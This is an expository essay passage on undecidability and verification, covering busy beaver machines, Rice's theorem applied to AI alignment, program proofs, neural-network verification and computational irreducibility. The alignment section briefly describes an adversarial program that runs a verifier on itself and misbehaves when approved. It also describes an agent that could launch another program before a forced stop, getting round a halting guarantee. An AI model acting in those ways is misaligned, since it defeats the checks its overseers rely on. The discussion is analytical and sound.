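Antihydra is one of the six-state machines that the methods could not settle. Researchers worked out in June 2024 that its thousands of small movements along the tape amount to a simple calculation. The calculation starts with 8 and repeatedly adds half of the current number, rounded down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. A counter starts at 0, goes up by 2 for each even number and goes down by 1 for each odd number. Antihydra halts if the counter ever reaches −1, meaning that odd numbers have turned up more than twice as often as even ones.

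The calculation is much like the one in the Collatz conjecture, though the rule is different. The Collatz rule halves even numbers, and triples odd ones and adds 1. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1. It is notoriously hard to prove, and Blanchard and colleagues expect Antihydra to be hard for similar reasons. In *BB(3, 3) is Hard*, Ligocki (2023) proposed calling such machines "Cryptids", after legendary creatures, because people have ideas about whether they halt but nobody can prove them.

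Antihydra almost certainly never halts. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives an argument that treats each number as odd or even with equal probability, like the toss of a coin. The counter then rises by half a point per step on average. Let *p*(*n*) be the chance that a counter now at *n* ever reaches −1. After one more step it will be at *n* + 2 or *n* − 1, so

*p*(*n*) = ½*p*(*n* + 2) + ½*p*(*n* − 1).

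The solution that equals 1 at *n* = −1 and approaches 0 as *n* grows is *p*(*n*) = *r*ⁿ⁺¹, where *r* = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Simulations have run 2³⁸ steps, about 275 billion, and the counter is now above 137 billion. On this model, the chance that it will ever fall to −1 is less than 1 in 10 to the power of 28 billion.

But each number is determined by the one before, not by a coin toss, and nobody has proved that the numbers behave randomly enough for the argument to work. Blanchard and colleagues warn that a bad probabilistic model can give a machine a 100% chance of halting even when a proof shows that it never halts. As with the share of black cells in Rule 30's middle column, we can forecast the outcome confidently but have not proved it.

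To establish *S*(6), someone has to determine whether Antihydra halts, and there are other obstacles too. On 21 November 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still listed the value as unsolved. *S*(6) is known to be greater than 10↑↑(10↑↑(10↑↑8)), where 10↑↑*k* is a tower of *k* tens, each the exponent of the one below it. Even the innermost number, 10↑↑8, has too many digits to write out.

Progress has still been quick. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) for September records that the number of unsettled six-state machines, counting equivalent ones once, fell from 964 to 797 that month, largely because people were using AI more. By 30 October it was 608, according to BusyBeaverWiki. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) describes a system, based on Google's model Gemini, that studies simulations of unsettled machines, finds Collatz-like rules for the machines and proves the rules correct in Lean.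 Such a rule can replace a huge number of single steps, but Antihydra shows that even a short, exact rule may not reveal whether the machine halts. Blanchard and colleagues predict that no one will ever prove the value of *S*(6), and cheerfully place this prediction in the tradition of Radó's and Brady's pessimism.

Larger machines can encode well-known mathematical problems. A 25-state machine checks the even numbers above 2 one by one and halts only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes, which would refute Goldbach's conjecture. In September 2026 Joseph Shunia published a 120-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Proving either conjecture would also prove that the matching machine runs forever.

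For some machines, even this approach fails unless mathematicians adopt stronger assumptions. One 748-state machine works through every proof in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and halts only if it finds a contradiction. A theorem of Kurt Gödel implies that ZF cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so no proof in ZF can show that this machine runs for ever or establish the value of *S*(748). The smallest machine with this kind of property may have far fewer states. The September bulletin mentions a 256-state candidate for a slightly stronger set of axioms and says a formal check is in progress.

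### When the limits reach neural networks

A neural network that makes one pass from input to output always halts, because it has a fixed number of layers and each performs a fixed amount of arithmetic. If its input also has a fixed length of *L* bits, there are 2 to the power of *L* possible inputs. Any question about its outputs is then decidable, since we could in principle settle it by trying every input. This is seldom practical, because even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10²³⁶ possible versions.

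Software runs a language model in a loop, adding each piece of text the model produces to its input, until the model produces a marker that ends the text. The model might never produce that marker, so the software normally stops it after a set number of steps. Even without this limit, a model that can read only a fixed length of text and makes no random choices must eventually stop or repeat itself, because it has a finite number of possible inputs.

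The situation changes if the network can also read and write an unlimited external memory. A Turing machine's table is a finite list, and a small network can reproduce it with one unit for each entry. Each unit switches on only for the right combination of state and symbol, and its connections to the output determine what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. A simple loop then carries out the instruction on the external memory and returns the new symbol and state to the network. Some Turing machines, called universal, can run any program written on their tape. A network that reproduces a universal machine's table can therefore do the same, and no algorithm can determine, for every starting content of its memory, whether it will halt.

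This shows only what a network with suitable weights could do, so it can't be used to predict what a network trained to write emails will do. Real networks also have limited memory, but so do ordinary computers, and people still find it useful to think of those as Turing machines because their memories are so large. An AI agent that runs in a loop, saves notes to files and reads them back can be treated in much the same way as any other long-running program.

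### Rice's theorem and AI alignment

Several researchers have applied these theorems to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) define a "judge" as a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. They call a system aligned if the judge would accept its output for every input. Rice's theorem then implies that no verifier can tell, for every possible AI program, whether it is aligned. Their example is an adversary, similar to Contrary, that contains the verifier and runs it on the adversary's own code. If the verifier approves the code, the adversary produces an unacceptable output.

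The conclusion is correct, but their proof sketch skips a case. They assume that a program that never halts lacks the property in question, which is false for properties such as never returning an insult. Applying the argument to the opposite property covers the missing case.

Rice's theorem may not tell us much about real AI systems. The adversary has to run the whole verifier before it answers, and a network that makes a single pass cannot do this if the verifier needs more computation than the pass provides. For networks with fixed-length inputs, a verifier that tries every input would in principle be perfect. A company checking its own model also doesn't need a verifier that works on every possible program. Checking that one model may still be hopelessly difficult, but for reasons other than Rice's theorem.

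Melo and colleagues consider the objection that real computers are finite. They reply that checking a finite computer would require a much bigger one, which would in turn require an even bigger one to check it. This overstates the memory needed, and the real obstacle is time. The method of running two copies at different speeds needs only a little more than twice the memory, and it can try different inputs one after another.

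They propose building AI systems from parts and operations with proven properties, instead of trying to verify an arbitrary system afterwards. They would also require every system to be certain to halt after a limited number of steps. They argue that this approach would make alignment decidable, though not necessarily quick to check, and they do not conclude that aligned AI is impossible.

Requiring programs to halt does not by itself make their behaviour decidable. Suppose a program takes a number *n*, runs some Turing machine for *n* steps, and returns an insult if the machine has halted by then and a greeting otherwise. This program always halts. But it returns an insult for some *n* exactly when the Turing machine eventually halts, so an algorithm that could check all such programs for insults would solve the halting problem. Melo and colleagues get decidability because they also assume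 inputs of a fixed length, which leaves a finite number of cases to test. They suggest that 2⁸⁰ steps of checking would be tractable. At a billion steps a second, that would take one computer about 38 million years, or a million computers about 38 years.

Their other suggestion avoids this search. The system runs the model, passes the output to the judge, and replaces anything the judge rejects with a harmless default. If the model and the judge both halt and the judge accepts the default, every output will satisfy the judge, and nobody needs to understand the model. Rice's theorem does not rule out this guarantee, but the guarantee is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice. They also note that the guarantee does not automatically extend to an agent in a loop if the judge checks only one output at a time. A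 series of acceptable actions might add up to something harmful. Making the agent halt would not fully solve this, because it could start another program before it stopped.

### Does autonomy imply undecidability?

In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) makes the more sweeping claim that any truly autonomous system must have undecidable future behaviour. If this were right, nobody could build an autonomous machine whose behaviour was predictable in every respect, however carefully they limited it.

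Under Azadi's definition, an autonomous agent must have internal states that do not depend only on its immediate input, its own internal logic must contribute to its actions, and it must both read and change its environment. These conditions are quite weak. A thermostat that switches the heating on below 18 degrees and off above 20 seems to meet all three. Between those temperatures, whether the heating is on depends on what happened earlier. The thermostat acts on this internal state, and it both measures and changes the temperature of the room. Yet it has only two states, and an engineer who knows how the room warms and cools can predict what it will do.

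Azadi derives undecidability from this definition by adding assumptions. One theorem concerns agents that can achieve "arbitrary goals". To prove it, Azadi uses the environment as the endless tape of a Turing machine and chooses the agent's rules so that the agent simulates a universal machine. This shows that some agents that fit the definition could run any program, but not that all of them can. A thermostat with two states has too few to simulate a universal machine in this way. The theorem that autonomy implies undecidability omits arbitrary goals from its opening statement, but its proof relies on the same construction. Azadi lists the assumption of unbounded resources among the framework's limitations.

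The result is correct under those assumptions but unsurprising, because an agent that can achieve any goal, including completing any computation, needs the full power of a Turing machine. Without the assumptions, a system can be autonomous in Azadi's sense and still be completely predictable. A system can also be hard to predict without having anything like goals, as is the case with Antihydra, which only multiplies and counts.

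## What can be proved about a program without running it

Turing's and Rice's theorems leave room for proofs about particular programs, and such proofs might replace much of the experimenting that Simon thought necessary. In 1969, the year Simon's lectures appeared as a book, the British computer scientist Tony Hoare called programming "an exact science" in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. He argued that everything a program will do when it runs can in principle be deduced from its text, together with axioms describing what each kind of instruction does. On this view, a designer who runs a program to see what it does could in principle have deduced the result instead.

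Simon had already conceded that a program's behavior can in principle be deduced without running it. He doubted that people could carry out the deductions for large systems, so Hoare's objection counts against his argument only if useful proofs can be much shorter than the computations they describe.

### A proof that covers every run

Hoare's example divides one whole number, *x*, by another, *y*, by repeated subtraction. It sets a remainder *r* to *x* and a quotient *q* to 0. As long as *y* ≤ *r*, it subtracts *y* from *r* and adds 1 to *q*. When it divides 17 by 5, *r* goes from 17 to 12, 7 and then 2, while *q* goes from 0 to 1, 2 and then 3, so the answer is 3 with remainder 2.

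That run shows only that the program works for 17 and 5. To cover every pair of numbers, we need a statement that stays true however often the loop repeats, which programmers now call a loop invariant. Here it is *x* = *r* + *yq*, and the proof goes like this:

1. Before the loop starts, *r* = *x* and *q* = 0, so the equation holds.
2. Suppose the equation holds and the loop runs once more. The new remainder is *r* − *y* and the new quotient is *q* + 1. Since (*r* − *y*) + *y*(*q* + 1) = *r* + *yq*, the equation still holds.
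3. The loop stops only when *r* is smaller than *y*. The equation still holds at that point, so *q* is the quotient and *r* is the remainder.

These steps are the same whether the loop runs three times or three trillion times. They prove a property of every output without computing any of them. The busy beaver deciders used the same idea when they searched for a set of configurations that no step could leave.

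The proof shows that the answer is right if the program finishes, but not that it finishes. If *y* is 0, the program keeps subtracting 0 and never finishes. If *y* is at least 1, the remainder shrinks on every pass, so the loop must end. Hoare acknowledged that his rules did not cover this argument.

A computer can hold numbers only up to some maximum, and machines differ in what they do when a calculation exceeds it. Some stop, some keep the maximum and some wrap round to zero. Hoare chose axioms for non-negative numbers that hold in all three cases, and he wanted programmers to state explicitly any further assumption about the machine.

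Hoare's full proof takes twelve lines, each justified by an axiom or rule, for a program that fits on two. He called such proofs "excessively tedious" and did not expect programmers to adopt them until better techniques arrived. But testing often took more than half of a project's time, and he thought proofs would eventually be worth the effort. If people also proved the compiler and the hardware correct, he wrote, their confidence in a program would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

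### Why critics thought program proofs would fail

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking the proof, that a program meets a written specification. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that it would fail because its supporters misunderstood why people believe mathematics. Mathematicians rarely write out every logical step. They explain a proof to colleagues, who retell it, generalise it and use it in their own work, finding errors along the way. Even so, Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. American and Japanese topologists once reached contradictory results, exchanged proofs, and could not find the mistake in either. Opinion began to favour the American result only when another group's proof agreed with it.

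De Millo and colleagues argued that program verifications are too long, shallow and dull to get the scrutiny that mathematical proofs get. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and gets back 20,000 lines of proof, which nobody will read. They also denied that verifying the pieces of a system would verify the whole. Programmers constantly change real software, and changing one line can ruin a program in ways they don't foresee. They pointed out that, as of 1979, nobody had verified a working system.

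Their argument about readers is weaker now that a proof checker such as Coq can check proofs too tedious for people to read. People need to trust only the checker and the statement it has checked. De Millo and colleagues did consider automatic verification, but predicted that for any real program the machine's message "will never read 'VERIFIED'". Researchers have since verified seL4, the kernel (the central part) of an operating system. Leslie Lamport, who replied to the paper the same year in a *Letter to the Editor*, later wrote that it had made some excellent observations but reached some wrong conclusions. He complained that it had left readers to choose between engineering with no verification and a version of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in.

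Another of their objections is harder to answer. What people want from a program is informal and the program is formal, so turning one into the other takes an informal step that no proof can check. That step may also be large. The payroll program for the French national railway had to handle more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for going uphill and another for going downhill.

The philosopher James Fetzer objected on different grounds. In *Program verification* (Fetzer, 1988), he distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which cause physical machines to do things. A proof can establish facts about an algorithm, but what a machine does is an empirical matter. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

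The response was furious. The letter *Editorial Process Verification* accused Fetzer of inventing the goal he attacked, since verification was never meant to provide an absolute guarantee. The logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), thought that such replies gave up too much of Hoare's original ambition. He answered that Fetzer's point holds for all applied mathematics. A theorem about a bridge is about a mathematical model of the bridge, and it applies to the real bridge only as far as the model fits. Such models fit computers unusually well because people designed computers to behave like the mathematics.

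Barwise's answer seems right, and it turns a philosophical dispute into a practical one about how well the models fit. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, adds that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. seL4's developers still test its speed, the configurations their proof leaves out, the code whose correctness the proof assumes, and whether the verified functions are the ones users wanted. But Paulson warns against relying on tests alone. A short drive can tell a driver a lot about a car, but a program may be like a car that drives beautifully and explodes if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it.

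### What happened when researchers tested a verified compiler

If critics of verification were right that a proof gives little assurance about real software, verified programs should fail about as often as others. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) produced evidence on this almost by accident in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. A compiler translates what a programmer writes into instructions for the machine, so a faulty one can introduce errors into a correct program. The researchers spent three years looking for faults in compilers for C, a language common in operating systems and medical devices. One of them, CompCert, came with a computer-checked proof that most of its stages preserve the program's meaning.

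Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs. It starts with one function and repeatedly chooses what to add, such as a loop or a sum, from a table of probabilities. It rejects choices that would be illegal at that point and discards any new fragment that fails its safety checks. Without these checks, two correct compilers could produce different results from the same program, because the C standard lists 191 kinds of operation with no defined result and 52 more where the compiler may choose between results. Each finished program prints a number calculated from the final values of its variables.

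The researchers could not predict that number without running the program, and they didn't need to. They compiled the same program with several compilers, ran each compiled version and compared the outputs. If one compiler's version gave a different output from the majority, that compiler was probably wrong. In principle all the compilers could produce the same wrong output, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers do so. About a tenth of the random programs seemed to run forever, so the researchers stopped them after a time limit.

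They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to eleven development teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC translated a small function so that it treated 1 as greater than 255.

CompCert had faults too. Six bugs that produced wrong code were in its front end, the part that first reads the program, which the proof did not cover. Two others arose because its description of the PowerPC processor did not specify that a certain number had to fit into 16 bits, so CompCert could produce an instruction that the processor could not represent. The next tool in the chain caught the error. The researchers also found a handful of crashes.

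The Csmith team found no wrong translations in the verified middle of CompCert, although they had found such bugs in that part of every other compiler they tested. By early 2011 they had spent about six years of processor time on CompCert, and its development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could no longer find wrong-code errors. In *Trust, But Verify*, John Regehr, a member of the team, describes later running two newer versions of CompCert on a million random programs each and again finding no mistranslations. GCC did nearly as well with its optimisations switched off, mistranslating one program in the first million and none in the second. Regehr expected it to mistranslate a few programs in every million with optimisations switched on.

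The proof therefore made a large difference to how the compiler behaved on real machines. The compiler's failures also fit the critics' warnings, since they occurred in parts nobody had proved correct or where the model of the machine was wrong. Csmith's failure to find a bug is independent evidence that the proof's assumptions were mostly sound, though it doesn't prove that no bugs exist. That evidence had to come from running the compiler, which supports Simon's view that computer science is not purely mathematical.

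### Proofs about neural networks

A compiler's designers can prove each stage correct because they know what that stage is for. Nobody knows what most individual weights in a neural network are for, so verification tools treat the network as one large formula and try to prove properties of its outputs, usually that a small change to the input cannot change the answer. Given a photograph that a network labels "stop sign", the tool tries to prove that the label stays the same for every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a set amount, whereas testing can only sample those images.

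Some provable properties are closer to what users want. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 small neural networks from a prototype system that warns drones about other aircraft. They proved, for example, that a network would always report no conflict if the other aircraft was far enough away. Each network had 300 hidden units, while dedicated tools at the time could handle only about 20.

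The units in these networks are rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their total if it is positive (on) and 0 otherwise (off). Once we know which units are on and which are off, the rest is linear algebra. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues found ways to skip most of these in practice, but also argued that no method is likely to be fast in every case because the problem is NP-complete. This means that anyone can quickly check a proposed solution, and that a fast way to find solutions could be used to quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

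Checking a solution is easy here, because anyone can run the network on an input that supposedly breaks the rule. To show that finding one can be hard, Katz and colleagues turned a standard logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle gives a list of conditions such as "*A* or *B* or not *C*" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "not *C*" becomes 1 − *C*. For a condition with parts *a*, *b* and *c*, one ReLU is enough to calculate

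1 − max(0, 1 − (*a* + *b* + *c*)),

which is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these results. With *n* conditions, its output can reach *n* only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for finding out whether the output can reach *n* would also solve the puzzle.

A network's inputs can take values between 0 and 1, such as a half, which mean nothing in the puzzle. Katz and colleagues add units to exclude these values, but their formula gives 0 for a half, which their condition allows. Replacing the formula with *x* − max(0, 2*x* − 1) fixes this. The new formula gives the distance from *x* to the nearer of 0 and 1, so requiring it to be 0 leaves only those two values, and the conclusion still holds.

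This difficulty differs from undecidability. Rice's theorem rules out a general method, however long it runs. Here a method exists, and it can be quick on some networks but may take far too long on others.

### How bound propagation works

Most leading tools pass a whole range of inputs through the network at once, so they don't have to examine every combination. Suppose a network has one input *x*, between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs that calculate *a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, −*x*). The output is *a* + *b*, and we want to prove that it never exceeds 1.5.

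The simplest method tracks the smallest and largest value each unit can take. Both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the method doesn't account for the fact that *a* and *b* can't both be 1. One remedy is to split the problem into cases by the sign of *x*. When *x* is positive, *b* is 0, and when *x* is negative, *a* is 0. The output is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the claim, but each further split can double the number of cases.

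A better remedy is to bound each unit with a sloping line instead of a fixed number. In this range *a* is never more than (1 + *x*)/2, and *b* is never more than (1 − *x*)/2. When we add the two bounds, *x* cancels out, so the output is at most 1, and no splitting is needed. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, uses bounds of this kind and adds splitting where they are too loose.

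*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven participating teams, up from eight in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The test networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was an image classifier about ten thousand times the size of one of the drone networks, and its tests changed anywhere from one pixel to all of them.

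Organisers set networks of these sizes as problems, but tools cannot reliably verify them. Transformers, the type of network used in language models, are hard to verify, so designers deliberately kept the competition's image-classifying transformers shallow and narrow, with only about 70,000 parameters. These classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and the tools had to handle brightness changes of just one step on the usual 256-step scale. A language model with billions of parameters is far beyond this scale.

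The gap that worried Fetzer also appears here. Many tools analyse a network as if it calculated with exact numbers, but real computers round them. A network might therefore break a rule that its idealised version provably obeys. Ladner and colleagues report that the organisers ran every supposed counterexample on a fixed version of standard software, and that some borderline cases could still give a different result on another system.

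### Why nobody can write the specification for good conversation

Verifying that a chatbot behaves well would require a precise statement of what to prove, which faster tools would not provide. For images, "no pixel changes by more than this amount" is a rough but usable substitute for "looks the same to a person". Text has no equally good substitute, because adding the word "not" can reverse a request, while a paraphrase may change every word and keep the same meaning.

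Specifying the right answers is even harder. Advice about medicine doses may be helpful or dangerous depending on who is asking and what they do next, which is part of what Simon called the outer environment. Even for the drone networks, Katz and colleagues proved facts about the warnings but left it to future work to show that following them would prevent collisions.

One way round this is to use another network to define success. One competition problem involves a network that generates pictures of a vehicle at a requested distance. Nobody has a formula for "this picture shows a car twenty metres ahead", so the specification uses a second network to estimate the distance from the picture. A successful proof shows that this estimate stays close to the requested distance. If the second network's estimates are inaccurate, the proof is still valid but the pictures may show the wrong distance.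 A specification that relied on an AI judge of good conversation, such as the one Melo and colleagues propose, would have the same weakness.

Narrower guarantees are easier to state. A developer could prove that the software around a chatbot always stops after a set number of steps, never sends a payment without a password, or never prints a phrase from a given list. These guarantees are useful, but a chatbot that meets all of them could still give terrible advice.

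### What changes when AI writes the proofs

AI has removed much of the labour that made Hoare's programme look impractical. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages. This undermines the 1979 argument that nobody would write or read enormously long proofs, because an AI can now write them and a small, trusted program can check them. It also weakens the complaint that software changes too often, since an AI can try to repair a proof whenever a programmer edits the code.

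Mathematics is a favourable case, however. The statement of the classification theorem is short compared with its proof, and mathematicians had agreed on what it meant long before any AI worked on it. The specification of a real program can be nearly as long as the program. If the specification contains a mistake like the one in CompCert's description of the PowerPC, a proof checker will accept a proof based on it, whether written by a person or an AI.

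A verification tool that an AI has written is different from a proof that one has written. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to create the tool vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition, ahead of several established tools. But when a tool in the competition reports that a property holds, nobody checks a proof line by line. The report counts as wrong only if someone produces a valid counterexample. The tool then loses 150 points, whereas a correct answer earns 10. Confidence in vibecheck therefore rests largely on its record in tests, as it does for ordinary software.

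De Millo and colleagues also argued in 1979 that proving a program matches its specification is valuable only if people arrived at the two independently. Programmers often weaken this independence by adjusting one to fit the other. The point matters more now because the same AI can write the program, the specification and the proof, in which case one misunderstanding can affect all three and the proof will still pass the checker. Someone who knows what the program is for still has to read the specification, and should probably also try the program out.

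## Computational irreducibility and the limits of shortcuts

A short proof like Hoare's can cover runs of any length, but Wolfram suggested that many systems have no comparable shortcut for predicting exact results. In a 1985 paper, *Undecidability and intractability in theoretical physics*, he treated physical processes as computations and considered how much work it takes to predict them. An astronomer can calculate where a planet will be in a century without following it round every orbit. Wolfram suspected that such shortcuts are the exception, and that finding a later state of most systems takes about as much work as the system itself does. He called this computational irreducibility.

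In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram supported the idea of computational irreducibility with a broader conjecture, the principle of computational equivalence. It holds that almost every process that isn't obviously simple carries out computations of equal sophistication. If that is right, a computer that tries to predict such a process has no general advantage over it. In *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011), Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten observe that Wolfram doesn't seem to take a position on whether the shortcuts don't exist or people just don't know them.

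### Rule 90 and Rule 30 side by side

In Rule 90, a new cell is black when exactly one of its upper-left and upper-right neighbours is black. Starting from a single black cell, the first rows are 1, 101, 10001, 1010101 and 100000001, with 1 for black and 0 for white. This is Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers coloured black. Each number in the triangle is the sum of the two above it, and a sum is odd when exactly one of the two numbers is odd, so the odd numbers follow the same rule as the black cells.

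The cell at position *x* after *t* steps is therefore black when the binomial coefficient C(*t*, *k*) is odd, where *k* = (*t* + *x*)/2. If *k* is not a whole number between 0 and *t*, the cell is white. A theorem of the French mathematician Édouard Lucas makes it easy to check whether the coefficient is odd. It is odd exactly when *t* has a 1 in every binary place where *k* has a 1.

For example, 1,048,575 is twenty 1s in binary, so every *k* passes the test. After that many steps, 1,048,576 cells are black, one at every second position. The next step is number 1,048,576, which is a 1 followed by twenty 0s in binary, so only *k* = 0 and *k* = *t* pass. Exactly two cells are then black, at opposite ends of a row more than two million cells wide. Someone who had watched the whole run might not have expected this, even though it is quick to work out.

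The formula exists because effects in Rule 90 add up. If the first row has two black cells, the result is the two single-cell patterns laid over each other, with a cell turning white wherever both are black. Rule 30 takes the XOR of the left cell and the OR of the other two. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, the OR of *b* and *c* is *b* + *c* + *bc*. Because of the product *bc*, the effect of one black cell depends on whether its neighbour is black, so we can't find the result by laying patterns over each other. Nobody has found a comparable formula for Rule 30.

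The look of the pattern a rule produces is a poor guide to whether the rule has a shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, give the example of Rule 158, which produces a fairly intricate pattern from a single black cell. Yet after an odd number of steps its row is 111 followed by copies of 0011, and after an even number it is copies of 1110 followed by a 1, so anyone can write out the thousandth row without computing the earlier ones.

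### What people can predict about Rule 30

Wolfram had wondered about his three questions for more than 35 years before he offered prizes for the answers. All three are still open, but mathematicians have proved several results about Rule 30 that hold at every step.

Some of its cells do have formulas. Every diagonal parallel to an edge of the pattern eventually repeats, and Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, shows how to describe the ones on the right exactly. After *n* steps, the cell seven places in from the right-hand end is black when

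C(*n* + 10, 14) + C(*n* + 1, 9) + C(*n*, 16)

is odd. This repeats every 32 steps, and a million is a multiple of 32, so after a million steps the cell has the same colour as at the start, which is white.

These formulas are less useful for the centre column. Its cell after *n* steps lies *n* places in from the edge, so each of its cells is on a different diagonal. Nersissian proves that the diagonals take longer and longer to repeat. The one that contains the centre cell after a million steps takes at least 500,001 steps to repeat. The method also builds each diagonal's formula from those of the diagonals before it, so finding a formula may take as much work as running the rule. Nersissian distinguishes the work of using a formula from the work of finding it.

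There has also been progress on whether the centre column ever repeats. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proves that no column can settle on one colour if the first row has at least one black cell but only finitely many. The proof runs the rule sideways, using the fact that a cell's new colour, its old colour and its right-hand neighbour determine its left-hand neighbour. If a column stays white for ever, the right half of the first row fixes the whole left half. Condrey shows that, unless the whole row is white, this left half must have black cells at every second place without end, which is impossible in a row with finitely many black cells.

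It follows that no column can stay black either. In a column that stays black, the new colour is always black, and so is the OR of the old colour and the right-hand neighbour, which means the left-hand neighbour must be white at every step. But Condrey has just shown that no column can stay white. The argument fails for Rule 90, where two black cells on either side of the centre keep the centre white for ever. Condrey's result rules out a repeating cycle of length one, but whether a cycle of length two is possible is still an open question.

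We can also be sure about averages if coin tosses determine the colour of every cell in the first row. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) states that the centre cell is then black with probability exactly one half at every later step. The paper's proof relies on the lemma that the XOR of a fair coin with anything is also fair, even if the two are related, which is false because the XOR of a coin with itself is always 0.

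The theorem is still true. If we change the colour of the cell *t* places to the left of the centre, the change moves one place to the right at each step and always reverses the colour of the centre cell after *t* steps. The possible starting rows therefore form pairs, in which one row makes the centre cell black and the other makes it white. This doesn't answer Wolfram's question about the frequency of black cells, which concerns one particular starting row.

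A positive answer to Wolfram's question about effort would not prove that Rule 30 is irreducible either, because he asks only whether the work must grow at least in proportion to *n*. The answer could still be yes if there were a method that took 1,000*n* operations, which would be an enormous shortcut for large *n*.

### Defining irreducibility without the word "formula"

Irreducibility has to be a claim about programs that give the right answer for every *n*, because, as Zwirn and Delahaye note, the fastest way to produce any one result is a program that just prints it. Anyone who already has the thousandth row, for example, can skip the computation. Zwirn also objects to defining an irreducible process as one that has no formula for its *n*th step, since "formula" has no precise meaning until we specify which operations a formula may use. If it may repeat an operation *n* times, the rule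 that defines Rule 30 is already a formula for its *n*th step.

Wolfram's wording, that the only way to reach step *n* is to go through all the steps before it, is too strict. A program could run Rule 30 with black and white swapped throughout, then swap them back in the last row. It would produce none of Rule 30's actual rows until the end, but it wouldn't be a shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye therefore needed to define what it means to follow almost the same path. They rejected definitions based on how complicated each result is, because a computation can take a huge amount of work to produce a single yes or no.

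Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, gives a revised version of their definition. If *f*(*n*) is the state after *n* steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. An enumerating machine for *f* is a Turing machine that, given *n*, writes out *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on up to *f*(*n*), in order. A program that runs Rule 30 row by row is an example.
2. An approximation of an enumerating machine writes out a series of other results, and a second machine can quickly convert each one into the matching value of *f*. If the fastest possible program takes time *T* to find *f*(*n*), converting the *n*th result may take a time of about *T*/*n*.
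3. The function *f* is strongly irreducible if every machine that computes it does so by running such an approximation and converting the last result.

If no program can find the *n*th row of Rule 30 in less than about *n*² steps, a conversion is allowed about *n* steps, which is enough to read a row and swap its colours. Zwirn and Delahaye originally required conversions to be faster than this, but Zwirn pointed out that the second machine would then not have time to write the row.

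They prove that if a function is strongly irreducible, no machine can compute it faster than the best enumerating machine, except by a constant factor. Suppose some machine *M* computes *f*. By the definition of strong irreducibility, *M* produces intermediate results on the way. We can modify *M* so that it pauses at each one, converts it into the matching value of *f* and writes that value down. This makes the modified machine an enumerating machine. The *n* conversions take at most about *T*/*n* each, so together they add no more than about *T*, and *M* itself needs at least about that long. The modified machine is therefore slower than *M* only by a constant factor. Since the modified machine can't be faster than the best enumerating machine, *M* can be faster than the best one only by a constant factor.

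The constant factor is unavoidable because a Turing machine with more symbols can always pack several cells into one square and process them together. Zwirn also defines a weaker kind of irreducibility, which requires the long route only for infinitely many values of *n*. It covers, for example, functions that are hard to compute at odd numbers but always equal 1 at even numbers.

The theorem also assumes that a fastest program exists, up to a constant factor. Manuel Blum proved in the 1960s that for some problems there isn't one, because every program that solves them is much slower than some other program. Zwirn excludes such problems because people have had to construct them artificially.

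### The search for a proven example

The definition makes Wolfram's idea precise, but Zwirn wrote in 2023 that nobody had proved that irreducible functions exist. Rule 110, Rule 30 and Langton's ant were only candidates.

Some earlier candidates for irreducibility were poor. Zwirn and Delahaye's list includes the powers of 2 in decimal notation, the factorials and the prime numbers. But we can find 2¹⁰⁰⁰ by squaring 2⁵⁰⁰, which we can find by squaring 2²⁵⁰, and so on, skipping most of the smaller powers. Zwirn later made the same point about powers of 3, and noted that a program can multiply the numbers in a factorial in any order, so it need not pass through the smaller factorials. Methods that go back to Ernst Meissel in the 1870s can count the primes below a limit without listing them all, and a program can use these counts to narrow the search for the *n*th prime.

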